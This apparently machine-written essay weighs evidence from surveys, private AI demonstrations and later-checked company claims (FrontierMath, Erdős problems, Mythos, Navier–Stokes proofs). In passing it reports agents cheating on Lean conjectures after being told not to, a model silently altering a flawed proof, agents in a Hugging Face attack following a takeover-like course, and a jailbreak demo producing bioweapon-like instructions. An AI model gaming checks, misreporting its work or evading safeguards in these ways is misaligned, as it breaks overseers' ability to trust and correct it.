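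Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would react to a future laboratory trial in which 25% of the group with language models succeeded, against 5% of the internet group. The median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The experts in the earlier study had said that a good score on a written test would multiply their estimate by five. Success in a laboratory is surely more direct evidence of danger than a test score, yet it produced the smaller stated reaction. The two studies questioned different people and worded their questions differently, which may explain the discrepancy, but it is still a reason to treat experts' statements about what would change their minds as a rough guide.

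### Eight weeks of argument

Argument alone seems to change informed people's beliefs very little. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were experts in the field. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and tried to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

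In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement was not simply a failure to understand each other. Such outcomes are common when academic opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

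The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. If the answer was no, the worried group would become less worried.

Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the typical sceptic and the typical worried participant. That figure averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely participants thought each one was. A sceptic who gives a demonstration a 5% chance of success may expect their view to change very little on average, but still change it a lot if the demonstration succeeds, so the small average does not show that a successful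 demonstration would have a small effect.

The exercise involved public arguments and took place in 2023, when the models were far weaker, so it provides little evidence about the effect of privately showing experts a new system. However, both groups said they would find it highly informative to see whether their peers changed their minds over time. A company that privately persuades one respected sceptic may therefore influence many others who never see the evidence.

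### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why he thinks advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised common objections. Soares also took questions from the audience.

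In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 people's answers to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the increase came from people who knew less about the subject beforehand.

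| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

The bottom row reflects the answers of two people, the only experts who changed theirs. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this is far too few to show that the event made experts less worried. The evidence that it did not make them more worried is stronger. Of the other 79 attendees, 29 (37%) raised their estimates. None of the ten experts did, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each had the same 37% chance of doing so.

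The event also made people more confident. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose by 0.3, and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to gain confidence, which they take as further evidence that people genuinely updated their beliefs. The pattern does support that conclusion, but a slick and misleading talk could produce it too. Until the correct answers are known, no one can use a survey to tell an informative talk from a misleading one.

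There are other reasons for caution. The speaker was also an author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Its typical estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers who answered a similar question. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so some attendees may have underrated theirs after hearing many new arguments.

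Soares showed no system and disclosed no secrets. If the pattern holds for private sessions, though, their effect depends on who attends. A legislator at his first AI briefing is more like the newcomers, who moved by 12 points after about an hour, than like the experts.

A guest can also be an expert in AI but new to the arguments about its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Because the survey measured knowledge and concern at a single point in time, it does not show that learning the ideas causes concern; people who are already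 worried may be more likely to read about them. Still, a professor of machine learning may well respond to a briefing on loss of control as a newcomer would.

### What the word "secret" adds

None of these studies tested the effect of secrecy. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that did, all about foreign policy. Participants gave secret information more weight than public information when they recommended what a government should do. They rated a government document more highly if they believed it had been secret rather than public. They also thought better of other people's decisions when they seemed to be based on secret information.

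Treating secrecy as a sign of quality has some basis, since governments do keep some of their best information secret. But they also classify a lot of trivial or mistaken information, and someone who can read the whole document can judge its quality without relying on its classification. The same holds for AI companies, which may keep a result private because it is important, embarrassing, or useful to a rival.

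Giving evidence even slightly more weight because it is secret can matter. Suppose a demonstration deserves a likelihood ratio of 4, which should move a guest from 20% to 50% confidence in a claim. If she treats the ratio as 6 because the demonstration is private, she will move to 60%, with the extra ten points due only to the secrecy.

These experiments used written information and did not involve AI. An expert who knows the subject and can question the developer may rely much less on the label. The third experiment applies more readily to AI briefings because it resembles the public's position. When an expert recommends a policy after a private briefing, the public cannot examine the evidence and may trust the recommendation more as a result.

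### Legislators and their staff

The clearest account of officials changing their minds involves a demonstration by a nonprofit, CivAI, rather than an AI company. In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described a CivAI app that got past the safeguards of two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got them to produce what appeared to be detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI showed the app privately about two dozen times in Washington to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

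Siddharth Hiregowdara, a co-founder of CivAI, recalled a meeting at a congressional office where, he said, a demonstration shocked senior national security staff. An AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier, by his account, that guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour they were shown. Hiregowdara is not a neutral witness, but his account includes what the staff had heard beforehand, which most such accounts leave out.

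CivAI's demonstration was very good evidence on that point. If a company claims that its safeguards prevent something, one real counterexample refutes the claim, even if the presenter tried a hundred times to get it. The best-of-ten calculation shows that a selected success is very weak evidence of general ability, but selection matters much less when testing a claim like this.

CivAI's demonstration was much weaker evidence that an amateur could make a biological weapon. TIME's reporter could not tell whether the instructions would work, and Google said it could not verify the research without reviewing it. Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". He also said that AI was "super helpful" with the practical knowledge people pick up in a laboratory. Active Site's trial tested a similar claim and found that models from the summer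 of 2025 gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. The trial did not involve poliovirus or anthrax, and its paper came out only in February 2026. But an official who left the demonstration convinced that an amateur could make a bioweapon with AI would have believed more than the best experiment of the period supported.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, came away "scared" from a closed-door demonstration in June 2026. According to Raw Story's account of his interview with Punchbowl News, Anthropic told Claude Mythos to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty its accounts, and the model did so. It could also fix the flaw. Another model, which Raw Story does not identify, produced a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker.

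Garbarino's description is too short to establish whether the bank was a simulation, how good its defences were or how many attempts the model needed. He then warned that someone at home could shut off a gas pipeline or raise the chlorine in a town's water, but those were his own examples of what might happen, and nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic demonstrated either.

It is also unclear how much the session changed his mind, because he already had plenty of reasons to worry. His committee's staff had received classified briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic in April, and by the time he spoke to Punchbowl News, the Trump administration had suspended the use of Mythos by foreign nationals. Representative August Pfluger said in April that a briefing on jailbroken models was very scary, but this doesn't show whether the briefing changed his mind either, since he described his reaction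 and not his earlier opinion.

Garbarino added that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. He may be right, but his remark resembles the attitude Ellsberg warned Kissinger about, in which people with access to secrets come to think everyone else is a fool.

### The Trump administration's change of stance

The largest apparent change among officials came in the spring of 2026. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The administration had also revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to safety-test AI systems and share the results with the government before release. About a year later, its officials were discussing a formal government review of new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to theirs.

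Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos. Officials believed the model could exploit software flaws well enough to threaten national security, and they opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Officials' actions suggest that they took Mythos's abilities seriously. The administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its contract with the Pentagon. While defending that decision in court, the administration was also helping government agencies work around the resulting restrictions so they could use Mythos. A government is unlikely to do this for a product it thinks is all hype, especially one sold by its legal opponent.

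It is much harder to attribute the change to private briefings. The National Security Agency was itself using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so its staff did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. Officials could also read Anthropic's public announcement and hear from the companies that were testing the model. Any of these could have persuaded them without a private briefing.

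Some of the other explanations have little to do with evidence about AI. David Sacks, who had dismissed warnings about AI as fear-mongering, had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, so the policy may have changed because different people were making it. The public had turned against data centres, which put the administration at odds with its own supporters. Critics suspected that officials wanted power over releases to punish "woke" models or extract favours from companies. The arrival of Mythos fits the timing best, but these other factors could have made officials more willing to act on it.

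To separate the explanations, a historian would need to know who saw what and when each person changed their position. If the officials who attended early briefings changed theirs before their colleagues did, and before the agencies had tried the model, that would support the theory that briefings matter. A simultaneous change by everyone after the public announcement would count against it.

### Mathematicians in Berkeley

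Experts who choose their own tests give better evidence about a system than guests at a staged demonstration, as the Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 in secret showed. In a later example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about 30 mathematicians in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Scientific American reported that they signed a nondisclosure agreement, discussed the problems only on the messaging app Signal, and could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve.

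The number theorist Ken Ono gave o4-mini a problem he considered suitable for a good doctoral student. He watched it study the literature, try a simpler version and reach the right answer in about ten minutes. He told the magazine that the model's reasoning had frightened him. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems the model could not solve.

Ono's account is good evidence that he was surprised. He had picked a problem in his own field and knew what a correct answer looked like, and the prize gave everyone a reason to find the model's weaknesses. But his account describes one success from one participant's perspective, and the ten failures received much less attention. Surveying all 30 mathematicians before and after the weekend would have been more informative than interviewing only the most impressed participants.

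The meeting was also less secret than it sounded. OpenAI had released o4-mini to the public the month before, and the agreement existed to keep the new problems out of future models' training data. Any mathematician could have had much the same experience at home with an unpublished problem. The Berkeley meeting added the time and incentive to test the model hard, and the company of colleagues who were just as surprised.

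### The investigators of the Hugging Face attack

The three outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, did have access to private evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had far more material than three people could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

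One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said that he and his colleagues lacked good ways to understand or oversee what AI systems are doing and trying to achieve when many of them work together.

Greenblatt's testimony is valuable because he was describing the limits of his own work. He also found that the usual tools for reading an AI system's records perform badly when there are many agents and a huge number of messages, which he could hardly have learned from a short demonstration. But it is hard to say how much his opinion changed, because he works on AI safety and probably had low expectations of those tools already.

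Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, was due to tell senators what she had learned. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, described plans for an hour-long bipartisan session on 16 September. The other scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was listed as a speaker.

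No company picks the evidence in a briefing like this, which removes one of the critics' objections, but some selection remains. Senator Bernie Sanders had spoken of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", and Hinton and Tegmark have both campaigned for more caution. A senator who wanted to know whether the danger was exaggerated would have had to raise that question herself. She would also have heard Cotra's findings second-hand, and Cotra had relied on AI summaries of some of the records. Asking two anonymous questions at the start and end of the hour, as at Harvard, would take little effort and would show whether such a session changes beliefs.

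### Hinton and Christiano's lecture

In November 2026 Hinton described how another expert had affected him. He had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years. Then, in Toronto, he heard a lecture by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Hinton said that, according to Christiano, "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", and he called that "terrifying" (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Hinton admitted he had not realised how close the danger might be.

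Christiano based his argument on public evidence. His main example was the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. He argued that AI was beginning to automate AI research, that training produces models that cheat to get high scores, and that the agents in the attack had followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures to a general audience and notes that Christiano was speaking only for himself. Some listeners may still have supposed that a board member knew more than he was citing, in which case the secrecy heuristic could have affected them even at a public lecture.

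The size of Hinton's shift is uncertain. He spoke of what "might" happen, and a person can think something might happen within 18 months while expecting it to take much longer. The two dates may also refer to different events, since Hinton had been talking about AI becoming smarter than people and Christiano mostly about AI taking control. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) notes that in September Christiano gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years, and it calls his projection a subjective estimate. Hinton did not say what probability he would now give.

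He was also already worried about AI. In December 2024 he had put the risk that it would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. A public lecture by someone he respects evidently made the danger feel much nearer to him. At the Harvard event, by contrast, none of the ten self-described experts became more worried, but Soares spoke before the incident that Christiano analysed.

Hinton then took the message to the leaders of the European Union, whom he addressed at a summit in Dublin two days after his remark. He had said that he would tell them about the 18 months and "see how they react". Leaders who already knew of Christiano's warning could easily have counted Hinton's as separate confirmation. Suppose Christiano's judgement deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, so that a leader who gave the danger a 20% chance should raise that to 43%. If she treats Hinton's report of the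 same judgement as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds by 3 again and reach 69%, without having learned anything new.

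## Did the private claims hold up once they could be checked?

The public can sometimes check a private claim later, when the company releases the system, publishes the proof or lets the people it briefed speak. Several well-known claims by OpenAI and Anthropic have become checkable in this way since December 2024. Most were true in some sense, though not always the sense their first audience would have understood.

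### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that the public could not use until the following April. The company said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, and that no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and ran the test itself. After the release, Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, tested o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

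Luck is unlikely to explain the 15-percentage-point gap between the two scores. Epoch AI used 290 problems and assumed that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. With samples of that size, two scores for the same ability would usually be within about 7 points of each other. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have allowed more computing per problem, used better software around the model, or benefited from the different set of problems. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the December preview on its own puzzles, said that the released o3 was a different model and ran with less computing.

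In December, OpenAI's presenters said o3 could solve about a quarter of FrontierMath, but the version it later sold scored far lower when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI's chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's result, but the presenters talked about the higher one. Viewers would still have been right to conclude that a model this capable was possible and would soon be on sale, since GPT-5 scored about 25% in Epoch AI's own test the following August.

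### Two claims about Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies often test their models on them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

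GPT-5 was publicly available, so this case did not involve secret access. The announcement wrongly claimed that the solutions were new, and outsiders quickly exposed the error because they could look up the papers. Finding a forgotten proof is a useful skill, but it is different from producing one. Someone who heard the announcement at a private meeting might have confused the two for much longer.

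In May 2026 OpenAI handled another Erdős claim much better. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model produced a solution to this unit-distance problem, and outside mathematicians received it early and verified it in a companion paper. They could not see how many attempts had failed, but they did not need that information to check the proof. They could also check whether the result was new, which nobody had done properly in October.

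### Mythos after the announcement

Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's April 2026 claims about Mythos Preview much better than others. Software maintainers had fixed the individual flaws that Anthropic described, which shows they were real. The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated attacks support the claim that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out attacks as well as finding flaws, though a simulation may be easier to attack than a well-defended company.

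The organisations using the model on their own code were better placed to judge it, but confidentiality agreements initially bound them. Anthropic loosened these in May, and Grant Bourzikas, the chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, then published what his staff had found. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, he described Mythos Preview as similar to other bug-finding language models, with the important exception that it could chain several minor bugs, of the kind that engineers leave in a backlog, into one serious exploit.

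Cloudflare's findings give the announcement as a whole mixed support. The company found a breakthrough in combining bugs, though the headline about thousands of flaws might have led readers to expect one in finding them. Its result agrees with Anthropic's Firefox experiment, where the large improvement over Opus 4.6 was in working exploits.

The total number of serious flaws is harder to confirm. A maintainer who patches a bug confirms that it exists, but may think it less serious than Anthropic did. Readers can partly check the total by looking for Anthropic's April hashes that have no matching report. Anthropic's deadline for releasing each hashed report is 135 days after it tells the software's owner about the flaw, so reports on flaws it had disclosed to owners by 7 April were due by 20 August. Some reports may be missing because Anthropic told the owners later.

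### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. If u is the velocity of an incompressible fluid and p its pressure, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time (a "blow-up" or "singularity"). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

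Proving any one of four statements would solve the official problem. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force, either in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Under statements C and D, the motion breaks down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force, again in infinite space (C) or in a repeating box (D).

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI told reporters on a call that an unreleased model had proved that blow-up can happen. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* complained that OpenAI had not yet published the proof, and argued that a mathematical claim is not a result until someone can check it. At the time, the reporters had little evidence beyond OpenAI's word, and the company had withdrawn its Erdős claim less than a year before.

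OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which has the same date, came with a paper and a version of the proof in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion, forming a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth and the energy finite. OpenAI claims that this establishes both statements C and D of the prize problem.

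About 10,000 copies of the model working at once reached the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, was "thrilled" that someone had solved it.

Some mathematicians may still feel cheated by the force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the problem without it because they assumed it would make no difference, and concludes that OpenAI has solved the problem as written but not as many experts imagine it. A and B could in principle still be true, so it is fair to object to calling the whole subject closed. But this objection doesn't show an error in OpenAI's claim, which named C and D.

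OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million prize is weak evidence that the company doubts its result, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats it as a sign of doubt. The Clay Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it pays, and the prize is small for a company that spent several million dollars on computing for the proof.

### Why a formal proof does not depend on access

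In Lean, an author writes every step of an argument in a precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before it and from a few standard axioms. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor or an unreleased model. Other people have written independent checkers, so readers need not rely on one piece of software.

Unlike the best-of-ten demonstration, such a proof is just as strong if many earlier attempts failed, because a false statement has no valid proof to find. Nobody outside OpenAI can afford to repeat the search with 10,000 agents, but one person with a computer can check the proof.

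A Lean proof can still go wrong in two ways. The file may contain a cheat, such as Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author skip a step, or a convenient extra axiom. Readers can search for both. The statement at the top of the file may also differ slightly from the famous problem. A definition with one missing condition can make a hard theorem easy, and a large group of agents looking for any way to succeed may well find such a gap. The Next Web mentions a Google DeepMind test of 100 agents on 71 Lean conjectures, in which 14% cheated after being told not to. So people still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof.

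### The mismatch between the paper and the code

OpenAI described its Lean files as formalisations of the results in its paper. A month later, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) disputed that description. They point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean is usually counted as successful as soon as Lean accepts its answer. If the written proof has a mistake, the system may find a different proof that works, and nobody will notice the mistake.

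A valid Lean proof does not show that the informal proof it was translated from is correct, because the model may fix an error during translation. In one example from school algebra, GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked to write that argument in Lean. That proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra produced a valid Lean proof using the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without pointing out the change.

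Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined, and an operation N⁻¹ that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order r can reach. The two versions are

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

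where C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it demands control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Undoing the differentiation may enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives may enlarge it by |k|^m, which leaves terms of size about |k|^−3. In two dimensions there are roughly r waves with frequency near r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r^−3 = 1/r² over all r, which is finite. The Lean proof adds up terms of size |k|^−4, which requires the fifth derivative.

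The other mismatch is in a step of the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two solutions. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the Lean proof uses a different argument.

Neither mismatch refutes the theorem. The weaker estimates were enough for Lean to verify the final result, and Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean establishes the theorem, while making no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. That result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still compare one paper with one set of files, as the three of them did.

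By early November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Anders Hansen, one of the three, believed that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. So the claim that blow-up is possible has held up well so far, but the claim that the code formalises the paper has not. Lean may not have checked the paper's intermediate results, which matters to mathematicians who want to reuse them.

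### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

OpenAI's announcement came about 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who later presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had been using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. They published their proofs with Lean files. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up their approach after hearing about their unpublished work.

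Both teams owed a great deal to an unusual method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing. As Quanta Magazine explains, they stacked infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combination blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Buckmaster and Alpöge found a way to keep it smooth for the Euler equations, and OpenAI's agents did so for Navier–Stokes.

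In Buckmaster's account, reported by Scientific American, OpenAI heard about the pair's progress in the week before the announcement and then turned its effort to forcing. He and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's Codex throughout and thought their sessions were private. Buckmaster asked Sébastien Bubeck, the former Microsoft researcher who now leads OpenAI's mathematics team, whether the model had been given access to those sessions. He says Bubeck told him no, but would not answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on user data.

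OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its work. It says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and decided to try its new model on all the prize problems still open. It gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so by its account the forced version was part of the plan from the start. It adds that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. On the press call, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that any person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem.

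OpenAI did concede that data from the pair's use of its products, stripped of identifying details, might have helped to train its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI says that it does not train on business customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Two people who both rely on OpenAI's statements could therefore disagree about whether the pair's sessions influenced the model.

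The methods provide only limited evidence that OpenAI's agents had inside knowledge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to the pair's. By Bubeck's account, though, OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means. It also proves a different result, since it needs no outside force. The similarity is weaker evidence if OpenAI's agents were likely to try forcing anyway. They could read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Suppose agents with inside knowledge would have used forcing 95% of the time. If agents without it would have used forcing 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. If forcing was so obscure that they would have used it only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5.

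The two sides also disagree about their private calls on 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, which would acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof. He says Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge because Alpöge worked for a competitor. He also says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

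OpenAI describes the same contact as an offer to publish at the same time and recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It says it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and learned only then that their result was about the Euler equations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Sam Altman backed him.

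The two versions may, in part, be less contradictory than they sound. The paper that Buckmaster describes would have presented OpenAI's result, so Bubeck could have wanted Alpöge's name off it without denying him credit for the Euler proof. The apology makes it likely that someone said something about Buckmaster's career, but not that they meant it as a threat. No independent account of the calls had emerged when The Next Web first reported on them, and people who weren't on the calls have no good way to choose between the two versions.

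A Lean file cannot show where an idea came from, because agents could have written the same valid proof whether or not they had seen the pair's drafts. To find out, an investigator would need the prompts, the agents' messages, the stored copy of the internet and the training data, all of which OpenAI holds. The company says it offered to show Buckmaster every prompt. The prompts could reveal whether somebody passed on the pair's ideas directly, but not whether the model had picked them up in training. An embedded evaluator with access to the training records could look for the drafts there, but would still find it hard to tell how much they had helped.

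The same goes for claims about how little help the model had. Scientific American relayed an early account that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt. According to the company's published description, its staff chose the versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Anyone who heard only the early account would have overestimated how much the model did alone, even though the theorem was true.

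### Yang–Mills and the November proofs

On 26 October OpenAI went back to announcing a result before others could check it. It said an unreleased model had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside physicists examined it.

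Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the statement in Lean matched the problem, and they published about a million lines of Lean code. The written proof remained private, with no reason given, and the members said they did not claim to understand it fully. The public had to trust OpenAI for two weeks before it could run the code. It must still rely partly on the committee's judgement that the Lean statement matches the problem, but other experts can now read the statement and disagree.

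On 20 November Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he and Buckmaster posted a new paper that claims blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. If the paper is right, it removes the main objection to OpenAI's result and shows that statement A is false. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the paper depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster have not released, so nobody else can fully check it.

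Checking of the Riemann proof is further along. The communities around Lean say they have verified it, and James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98% or 99%. Hindustan Times adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement in the code matches the real hypothesis, which running the checker does not establish. This should be easier to confirm than for Yang–Mills, because the hypothesis is short and Lean's standard library already defines the zeta function.

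### The record so far

| Claim | First audience | What outsiders could check later | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 solves about 25% of FrontierMath | The public, without access | The released model | About 10%, on a changed model |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Readers of X | Earlier papers | False; OpenAI's executive deleted the post |
| A model solved the unit-distance problem | Chosen mathematicians | The proof | Confirmed |
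| Mythos Preview is a major advance in attacking software | Partners and governments | Their own tests and code | Supported for building exploits; less clear for finding bugs |
| Navier–Stokes can blow up under a smooth force | Buckmaster, then reporters | The Lean code | Has held up |
| The Lean code formalises OpenAI's paper | The public | Both texts | Wrong in at least two places |
| OpenAI's agents did not see the pair's unpublished work | Buckmaster, then reporters | Very little | Unresolved |
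| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | Five physicists | The Lean code | Has held up; written proof still private |

These claims are not a fair sample of what companies tell people in private, because nobody can check a claim that never became public. Suppose that half of a company's private claims are true, and that it publishes 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Then 80% of its published claims are true, but only 20% of its unpublished ones are. A legislator who trusted an unpublished claim because of the company's public record would be making a serious mistake. The mistake would be smaller if the company kept claims private mainly for security, since a claim about an unpatched flaw may be just as accurate as one about a patched flaw.

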